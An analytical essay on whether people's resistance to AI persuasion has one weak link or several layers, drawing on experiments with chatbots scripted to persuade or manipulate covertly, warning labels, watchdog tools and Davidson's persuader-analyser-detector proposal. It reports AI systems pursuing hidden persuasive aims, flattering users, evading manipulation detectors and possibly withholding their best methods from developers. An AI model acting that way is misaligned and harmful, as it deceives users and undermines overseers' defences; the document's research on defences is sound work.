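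## Whether resistance to persuasion has one weak link or several layers

Someone who believes everything a persuader says may still forget it or never act on it. The single-flaw argument mostly leaves out such failures, because its premise is that exploiting one flaw is enough to produce the harmful result. If a persuader has to get past several barriers in turn, getting past one may achieve very little.

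### Weakest links and layers

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguished several ways separate efforts can combine. Under the weakest-link rule, the result equals the smallest contribution. If each family on an island maintains its own stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Under the best-shot rule, the result equals the largest contribution, as when several laboratories race to find the same cure. The single-flaw argument applies the best-shot rule to the persuader, since only its most effective tactic matters, and the weakest-link rule to the target.

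An attacker must get past every barrier in a layered defence. The psychologist James Reason compared such barriers to slices of Swiss cheese. As *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains, each barrier between a hazard and a patient has holes, and harm occurs only when holes in every barrier line up. If a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse each miss one dangerous prescription in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one in a thousand reaches the patient.

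In Reason's model, the holes in the layers of defence open and close at random, but a manipulator can wait until several are open at once. A call late on a Friday may reach a tired employee whose manager has gone home and whose bank has closed. Layers that fail for the same reason protect less than their number suggests. Similarly, combining persuasion tactics adds less when they work on the same people.

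In computer security, Richard Bejtlich argues in TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) that defenders need to detect only one sign of an intruder to start responding, even though the intruder needs to exploit only one victim. The more systems the intruder enters, the more likely somebody is to notice. For detection, the at-least-one formula favours the defender. If each message from a manipulator has an independent 3% chance of arousing suspicion, the chance that at least one of 50 messages does so is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%.

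Bejtlich adds that detection depends on how much defenders can see. A company can monitor its own network, but friends and relatives rarely see someone's private conversations with a chatbot.

Suspicion also has to change what the target does, and two experiments had different results on whether it does. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their conspiracy beliefs, which still fell by 9.1 points. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 British participants talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign, and disclosing its persuasive intent made it less persuasive. A campaign has an obvious interest in one side, which may explain the difference. The AI in *Just the Facts* also relied on evidence, and it was much less persuasive when the researchers told it not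 to use any. People may accept evidence they find convincing even when they know it is meant to persuade them.

### McGuire's chain

In 1969 the psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into six stages, which *The Development of the Hierarchy of Effects* lists as presentation, attention, comprehension, yielding, retention and behaviour. The persuader has to put a message in front of someone, who must then notice it, understand it, agree with it, remember it and act on it. Let s₁ be the chance of passing the first stage, and let each later s be the chance of passing that stage for someone who has passed all the earlier ones. The chance of getting to the end is then

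s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅ × s₆

If each of the six stages has a 50% chance of succeeding, 1.6% of people act on the message. If each has a 90% chance, 53% do. On this account, a failure at any one stage is enough to protect the target.

Skill at arguing mainly affects whether people agree. If every stage has a 50% chance of success and an AI makes agreement certain, the overall chance of success rises only from 1.6% to 3.1%. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*, which describes an American campaign to get children exercising, draws on McGuire to conclude that a campaign has to reach a great many people to have a measurable effect, because it loses part of its audience at each stage.

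*Good Arts, Good Mental Health®* measured these losses for a campaign that promoted the arts as good for mental health. The researchers surveyed 661 people in Western Australia.

| Stage | Share of those who passed the previous stage | Share of everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the message | 24% | 24% |
| Understood it | 49% | 12% |
| Agreed with it | 97% | 11% |
| Intended to act on it | 72% | 8% |

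The campaign lost most people before they had a chance to disagree. Few people would object to such a harmless message, so a more controversial one would probably lose many more at the third stage. However, 42% of all respondents intended to do what the message recommended, including many who had never noticed it. Some of the 8% would presumably have intended to do so anyway, so the campaign may have influenced fewer people than the table suggests.

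The number of stages is as arbitrary as the number of levers. According to *Effectiveness and Efficiency of Persuasive Space Graphics*, McGuire later used twelve steps, including relating the message to what one already knows and retrieving it from memory. If people had a 50% chance of passing each of the twelve steps, only one in 4,096 would get to the end, but dividing a step in two doesn't make anybody harder to persuade. *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies* groups the steps into two stages, receiving a message and yielding to it.

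People can also skip stages. Someone can buy travel insurance because the box was already ticked, without ever noticing it. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, effects on attitudes were almost unrelated to effects on signing, which is hard to reconcile with a strict sequence from agreement to action.

Having to pass several stages also doesn't stop a persuader who has enough tactics for each one. Suppose the persuader has ten independent tactics at every stage, each with a 10% chance of working. It passes any one stage 65% of the time, but all six stages only 7.6% of the time. With thirty tactics per stage, it passes all six 77% of the time. The target would have to put up with many attempts, so how well the stages protect people depends partly on how soon they walk away.

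### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued in secret

Most persuasion experiments skip the first steps of McGuire's chain, because the participants have already agreed to pay attention. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) write in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change "under enforced exposure". In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But the video of a human advocate lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while participants could spend up to 500 seconds with a chatbot, which is more time than most voters would give a campaign.

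Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, so how much persuasion they met depended on their ordinary use of the chatbot. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, and the third then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

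Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to take a person from the median to about the 51st percentile. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to reach the 64th. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shift was 1 percentage point after the hidden persuasion and 21 after the open conversation.

The hidden persuasion may have failed because people seldom saw it. If the arguments persuaded everyone who saw them as much as the open conversation did, and had no effect on anyone else, a shift of 0.034 would mean that about 9% of users saw them. Alternatively, many people may have seen arguments that were too cautious to have much effect. Hiding the attempt to persuade also made the chatbot that sold e-books less persuasive in the experiments by Salvi and colleagues.

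If people rarely saw the arguments, a more determined operator could make the chatbot raise the policy itself, though users might then notice and leave. If the arguments were too cautious, a more skilful model might persuade more effectively without being more obvious. Timing could also explain part of the gap, because the open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use and its effect had less time to fade.

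Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. This is the best evidence so far that, for political opinions, one effective means of persuasion is not enough. But the experiment covered a single economic policy, and even a shift of one percentage point could matter in a close vote. The chatbot also argued against whatever each person believed, so the changes would partly have cancelled out, whereas an operator trying to win an election would push everyone in the same direction.

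### Campaigns and influence operations

During the 2026 American midterm elections, some campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds.

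*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 10,000 voters targeted, that is 170 replies and 17 to 34 long conversations. Even if the chatbot changed the vote of one in ten people who replied, it would gain only 17 votes. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, similarly reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. Some voters may also resent being approached this way, since Jungherr and Rauchfleisch report penalties for both persuasion and the use of AI in political outreach.

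Tadepalli calls the conditions in experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have volunteered their attention, may not hold their views strongly, and trust the AI by default. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, agrees that persuading people is easier than getting their attention.

The cost of reaching people also limits how much a campaign can save by using a chatbot to write its arguments. Simon cites an estimate from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Zhongren Chen and colleagues, 2025) that accounts for both the cost of getting people to receive a message and the chance that they accept it. A chatbot would cost between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That would save a campaign only a quarter to a half of the cost, even though the chatbot writes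 arguments almost for free.

Some of Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans, who did about 90% of this spending, lost badly and did worse than the polls had predicted. But many things decide an election, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. An AI-generated video is also a fixed message, so its failure is weak evidence about how well AI persuades in conversation.

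Foreign influence operations have had little success either. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. According to Tadepalli, many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, OpenAI can report only the operations it finds, and the most successful ones may be the hardest to find.

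Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, puts current AI somewhere between a median person and a median professional at persuasion. Linch defines persuasion broadly to include building relationships, capturing attention and creating ideologies, so an AI could win nearly every debate and still rank low. The estimate is well below what experiments suggest, because Linch gives them less weight than the apparent lack of effects in the world. Linch also thinks experiments may not show everything the models can do.

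The failure of past campaigns is weak evidence about how stronger systems would perform. OpenAI began publishing its reports in 2024, when models were much weaker, and the people running campaigns in 2026 were still experimenting. A better model would probably persuade more of the people who reply, but it would also have to get more people to reply.

### When the persuader already has someone's attention

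A person who asks an AI assistant a question has already given it their attention. A Pew Research Center survey found that about half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them (cited in McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Millions of people ask chatbots about elections, and the chatbots sometimes get voting facts wrong or recommend candidates.

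In McGuire's chain, such an assistant starts at the third stage. If the remaining four stages each have a 50% chance, its overall chance is 6.3%, four times that of a persuader who starts at the first stage. If the user can also act immediately, for example by buying something in the same window, memory no longer matters and the chance doubles to 12.5%. People may also resist less, since Tomaino found that they argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI.

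Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their own household budgets, and the AI usually recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but it largely didn't change how they explained inflation or how well they understood economics.

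A short conversation changed what people did with their money, but Kalla's eight weeks of hidden arguments hardly changed opinions. The people with budget questions wanted to know what to do, and nothing suggests they had a firm view for the AI to overcome. A dishonest assistant could therefore have more influence over the practical decisions people bring to it than over the opinions they already hold.

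Resistance to persuasion may work differently in emotional relationships. In the small experiment on romance scams, volunteers came to trust an AI within a week. An AI companion can bring up any subject, and its user may want to please it. Kalla's result is little guide to how someone who has confided in the same companion every night for a year would respond, and the reports of delusions after long conversations with chatbots are a reason not to assume that such people are safe. But we can't tell from those reports how common such delusions are or how often the chatbot caused them.

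### How long the effects last

A change of mind has to last only until the person makes the decision, which may be a few seconds away for a purchase or months away for an election.

Comparing two studies suggests that most of the AI's persuasive effect fades quickly and a small part lasts. In the first month after the political conversations studied by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect faded at a rate that, if it continued, would halve it about every three weeks and leave roughly 1% after five months. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, about 15% of the effect remained after five to ten months. The comparison is rough because the models and issues were different.

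Effects on conspiracy beliefs seem to last longer than effects on political views. Linch cites the 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which conversations with an AI reduced belief by 20% and the reduction was still present two months later. This may be because new evidence for a debunked theory seldom appears, while people hear new arguments on both sides of a political issue every week.

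A persuader can make up for fading by repeating itself, but only up to a point. Suppose that one conversation a month adds 10 points and that 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next. The effect just after each conversation then climbs towards

10 / (1 − 0.4) = 16.7 points

and stops there. Even this is optimistic for the persuader, because it assumes that the twentieth conversation works as well as the first.

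As a persuasive effect fades, other people also have time to step in. When Costello and colleagues had a model promote a conspiracy theory, a later correction more than reversed the effect, but a correction can't recover money that someone has already sent.

### Which decisions have one link

The number of links depends on what the persuader still needs after its first success.

| Decision | What the persuader still needs |
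|---|---|
| Reading out a bank security code | Nothing from the target |
| Starting a subscription with one click | The customer keeps overlooking the charge |
| Making a payment that two people must approve | The second person also approves it |
| Voting for a candidate | The voter stays persuaded, turns out and resists the other side |
| Joining a political movement | The recruit keeps agreeing for weeks while friends and family can object |

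Getting someone to reveal a security code over the phone fits the single-flaw argument almost perfectly, provided the caller can get the target to answer and listen. The Arup fraud also comes close, although the employee made 15 transfers and could have become suspicious before any of them. Voting and joining a movement fit the argument badly, because a persuader who exploits one weakness early on still has most of the persuading left to do.

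Many of these steps lie outside the mind. A bank adds one when it holds large transfers for a day, and a shop removes one when it stores customers' card details. A person can therefore lose their savings through one mistake, even if changing their politics would take many steps.

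## Whether each lever needs its own defence

Defences that check the action instead of the message count against the premise that a defender must guard each lever separately, because they work whatever the persuader said. Examples are waiting periods, calling back on a known number, second signatures and the right to cancel. A bank that holds every large transfer for a day doesn't need to know whether the customer is frightened, flattered or tired. Some other defences, such as learning to recognise false urgency, do protect against only one lever.

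A persuader with ten independent levers that each work 10% of the time succeeds with 65% of people. If a check on the final action stops four out of five of those successes, the rate falls to 13%. A person using lever-specific defences would have to become immune to nine of the ten levers to do better. With thirty levers, the same check limits the rate to 19%, and a person would have to become immune to 28 of them to match that. The calculation assumes that the persuader can't talk the target out of the check.

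### Defending against Daniel

The table shows how several defences would affect Daniel's invented message, which gave a bank customer 20 minutes to move their savings.

| Defence | Effect on the scam | How Daniel could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that banks don't set 20-minute deadlines | Removes the urgency | Leave out the deadline |
| Knowing that scammers invent what "most customers" do | Removes the social proof | Leave out the other customers |
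| Calling the number on the bank card | Exposes Daniel, whatever he wrote | Persuade the customer not to call |
| A one-day hold on large transfers | Gives the customer time to calm down and ask someone | Stay in touch until the hold ends |
| Approval by a second person | Forces Daniel to fool two people | Get the customer to vouch for him |
| A login key that works only on the bank's real website | None, because the customer makes the transfer | Not needed |
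| A right to cancel | Lets the customer recover the money if they realise in time | Move the money on quickly |

Calling the bank is only a habit, and Daniel can use his levers on that habit too, for instance by claiming that criminals have bribed the branch staff. A hold that the bank enforces is harder to defeat because even a customer who fully believes Daniel can't waive it. Even a general defence has limits. The login key would make a stolen password useless, so it would protect against any message asking for one, but it wouldn't stop a payment that the customer chooses to make.

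### Inoculation against manipulation techniques

The best-studied lever-specific defence is inoculation, which William McGuire developed in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. People meet a weakened form of manipulation and learn to refute it before they encounter the real thing. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues describe short videos they made to do this. Each video warns viewers that someone may try to mislead them, explains what is wrong with one technique, and then gives a harmless example, such as a scene from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The videos cover emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dilemmas, scapegoating and personal attacks.

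*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) reports that a field trial showed the videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users at roughly five cents a view, and that viewers became better at identifying manipulative content. But Daniel's message uses at most one of the five techniques, and learning all five would teach a viewer nothing about false authority or unrequested favours.

Recognising a technique also doesn't guarantee better judgement. In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues tested a video about emotional language in five experiments. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the video helped people spot emotional manipulation, but it helped them tell true content from false only when they were also prompted to think about accuracy. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological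 inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) found that inoculation had limited effect when nobody asked people to look for tricks.

Researchers also disagree about whether inoculation makes people more discerning or just more suspicious. Suppose a test contains ten false headlines and ten true ones. Before training, someone rejects six of the false headlines and two of the true ones. Afterwards they reject eight false ones. If they still reject only two true ones, they have become more discerning. If they now reject four true ones, they are no better at telling true from false by the standard measure, from signal detection theory. A test that used only false headlines would show the same improvement in both cases.

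Two large analyses reached opposite conclusions about whether inoculation improves discernment. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that inoculation games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general. Two members of that team, van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, have long worked on inoculation. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more willing to call information false but didn't improve their discernment, while paying them for correct answers did.

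The choice of headlines may explain some of the conflict. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, a study of an inoculation game, points out that a general rise in suspicion can look like better discernment or like no effect at all, depending on how believable the true and false headlines were to begin with. Even on a favourable reading, the benefit is small. One meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, reports that inoculation improved people's choices about what to share by 0.18 standard deviations.

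If the sceptics are right, inoculation works more like a general defence than its inventors intended. A more suspicious person rejects more manipulative messages, whatever technique they use, but also rejects more of the honest ones.

The protection also fades, typically within weeks. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* cites a study in which the benefit of a 15-minute game disappeared within two months, but lasted at least three months when participants took repeated tests. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) likewise found, in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, that reminders make the protection last longer. A person who had to guard against dozens of levers this way would need many reminders.

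### Labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI. The disclosure does little to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and believing that an AI rather than a human expert had written them made no significant difference. Some studies surveyed in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) found that people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label, but an argument that people rate poorly can still change their minds.

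The British experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested an AI label in live conversation. The chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. The label probably had little effect because participants didn't need it. In every group, at least 98% of them knew they were talking to an AI.

A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. The shift fell to 6.3 points, and the disclosure had an estimated protective effect on all 60 policy issues. People who knew the chatbot's purpose also argued back more. The disclosure also said that the chatbot would use facts and evidence, but people can't learn to reject facts as a trick. Most of the protection therefore probably came from knowing the chatbot's goal, which is useful against any lever.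 A short general warning before the conversation may also help, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), although the forewarning in *Just the Facts* made no detectable difference.

Warnings seem to do less against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that treated their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those who saw it trusted the chatbot less and found it less objective, but they were just as sure as the others that they were in the right, and no more willing to repair the relationship. They also felt just as understood and cared for, which may be how the flattery worked. Ibrahim and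 colleagues worry that such labels offer a "false sense of protection".

People can be influenced by evidence they know to be fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. In the second, viewers rated an official's guilt on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 2.14 with no warning and 0.62 when a notice beforehand identified the video as a deepfake. It was −0.29 among viewers who saw a version in which background noise covered the confession. The warning therefore removed about three fifths of the video's influence. Because the official was fictional, some viewers may have treated the video as part of the story they had to judge, which would exaggerate the influence that remained after the warning.

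### Assistants that watch the conversation

Software could watch for many levers at once, so people wouldn't have to remember them all. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a browser tool with an animated dog that warns users when a chatbot seems to be manipulating them. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use manipulative behaviours, such as flattery and favouring particular brands.

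Participants without the tool followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, while those warned at the moment of manipulation followed 53.7%. Neither teaching people about the behaviours beforehand nor giving warnings that required a written response significantly reduced the rate. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed moderate benefits.

Participants could also flag manipulative replies themselves, but 80% never flagged one, and the successful warnings didn't significantly increase flagging. The tool changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation. Warnings on phishing emails also worked better than training, so this protection may last only while the tool is running.

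*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect. Its 488 participants asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the AI's third reply, half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, their interface labelled replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and they could click to see the exact phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. Beliefs moved towards the AI's aim by 3.3 points out of 100 in this group and 15.3 in the other.

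However, the AI chose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface read that plan instead of detecting the tactic from the text. A real manipulator would hide its plan. Smith and colleagues had tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, barely better than chance.

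The experiment also can't show whether naming the tactics helped. The interface combined lever-specific labels with a general warning and information about the AI's aims, and revealing a chatbot's purpose had halved its effect in the British experiment. A third group that saw only the general warning and the aims would have isolated the effect of the labels.

### Using AI to find the techniques first

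Tom Davidson, who writes about risks from advanced AI, has proposed a way to guard each lever cheaply. In *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022), a draft of an essay he published in 2023, he compares the method to finding and repairing flaws in software. It has three main steps:

1. In a secure setting, developers train a "persuader" AI to convince people of statements that experts already know to be true or false.
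2. An "analyser" AI studies the conversations and describes the manipulation techniques in terms that people can check.
3. Developers train simpler "detector" AIs to recognise those techniques.

The persuader then tries again on people aided by a detector, which pushes it to find new techniques, and the cycle repeats until it finds no more. Developers would release the detectors but never the persuader. They could use the detectors to monitor chatbots and to train them to favour asymmetric techniques, which work better for truths than for falsehoods.

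A detector might flag a style of argument that is three times as common in arguments for false claims as in arguments for true ones. If one claim in ten is false, only 25% of the flagged arguments would support false claims, so users who rejected all of them would reject three true claims for every false one.

Commenters on the essay objected that the catalogue would be dangerous, because criminals and autocrats could use it and it is hard to teach the public to resist a technique without revealing it. One compared the project to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Davidson's draft also lists the risk that a powerful technique leaks before any defence exists. Keeping the catalogue secret and releasing only the detectors would reduce this risk, but a manipulator with access to a detector could rewrite a message until it passed.

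Other objections concern what the catalogue would leave out. People may be unable to understand some techniques, and others may work only in a particular context, such as explaining why a piece of code is safe. A persuader AI might also hold back its best methods if it knew developers were using it to build defences. One commenter doubted that the method could work for philosophy, which has no agreed list of true and false statements to train on. A chatbot can also undermine a group just by never saying anything good about it, so that no single message contains a trick. Davidson suggests catching this by comparing a chatbot's answers about many groups.

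Davidson expected the method to help people supervise AIs somewhat more capable than they otherwise could, but not superintelligent ones. Smith and colleagues had trouble labelling tactics, which suggests that the third step is hard even with techniques people already know.

### The price of general defences

A rule that applies regardless of the message also delays honest people. If one large transfer in a thousand is a scam, a bank that holds all of them for a day delays 999 legitimate payments for every scam it has a chance to stop. Holding only payments to new recipients would delay fewer legitimate payments, though some of those still delayed would be for house purchases or urgent repairs.

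Warnings cause less delay than temporary blocks, but people get used to them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite security research in which interfaces that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. A right to cancel puts almost no burden on honest customers, but it helps only those who change their minds. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, few of the readers who had kept their book changed their minds after learning which titles were sponsored.

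General suspicion can also make people doubt true information. In the deepfake experiment, a general notice that deepfakes exist lowered belief in a genuine confession from 2.18 to 1.49. Labelling only some items creates the opposite problem, because people then find the unlabelled ones more credible, according to the review of earlier work in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). Disclosing a chatbot's intent could weaken a health agency's accurate advice as well as a campaign's propaganda.

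### Opinions have no checkpoint

General defences work because a payment or a login has to pass through a point where someone can stop it. A gradual change of opinion has no such point. Someone who comes to distrust a neighbouring group over months of conversation never makes a request that a bank or an employer could hold for a day. If that distrust changes how they vote, nobody else can review the vote first, because ballots are deliberately secret.

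People still have some protection because persuasive effects fade and friends raise objections, but a chatbot they use every day can keep renewing its influence.

The other general defences for beliefs apply to the persuader. They include instructing the AI to be accurate, as in the conspiracy experiments, and disclosing a chatbot's purpose. Neither requires a list of levers, but both depend on whoever runs the AI, and an operator who wants to mislead people can also lie about the chatbot's purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* therefore argues for making such disclosures legally binding and open to audit, but these rules would still not reach an operator who hides from regulators.
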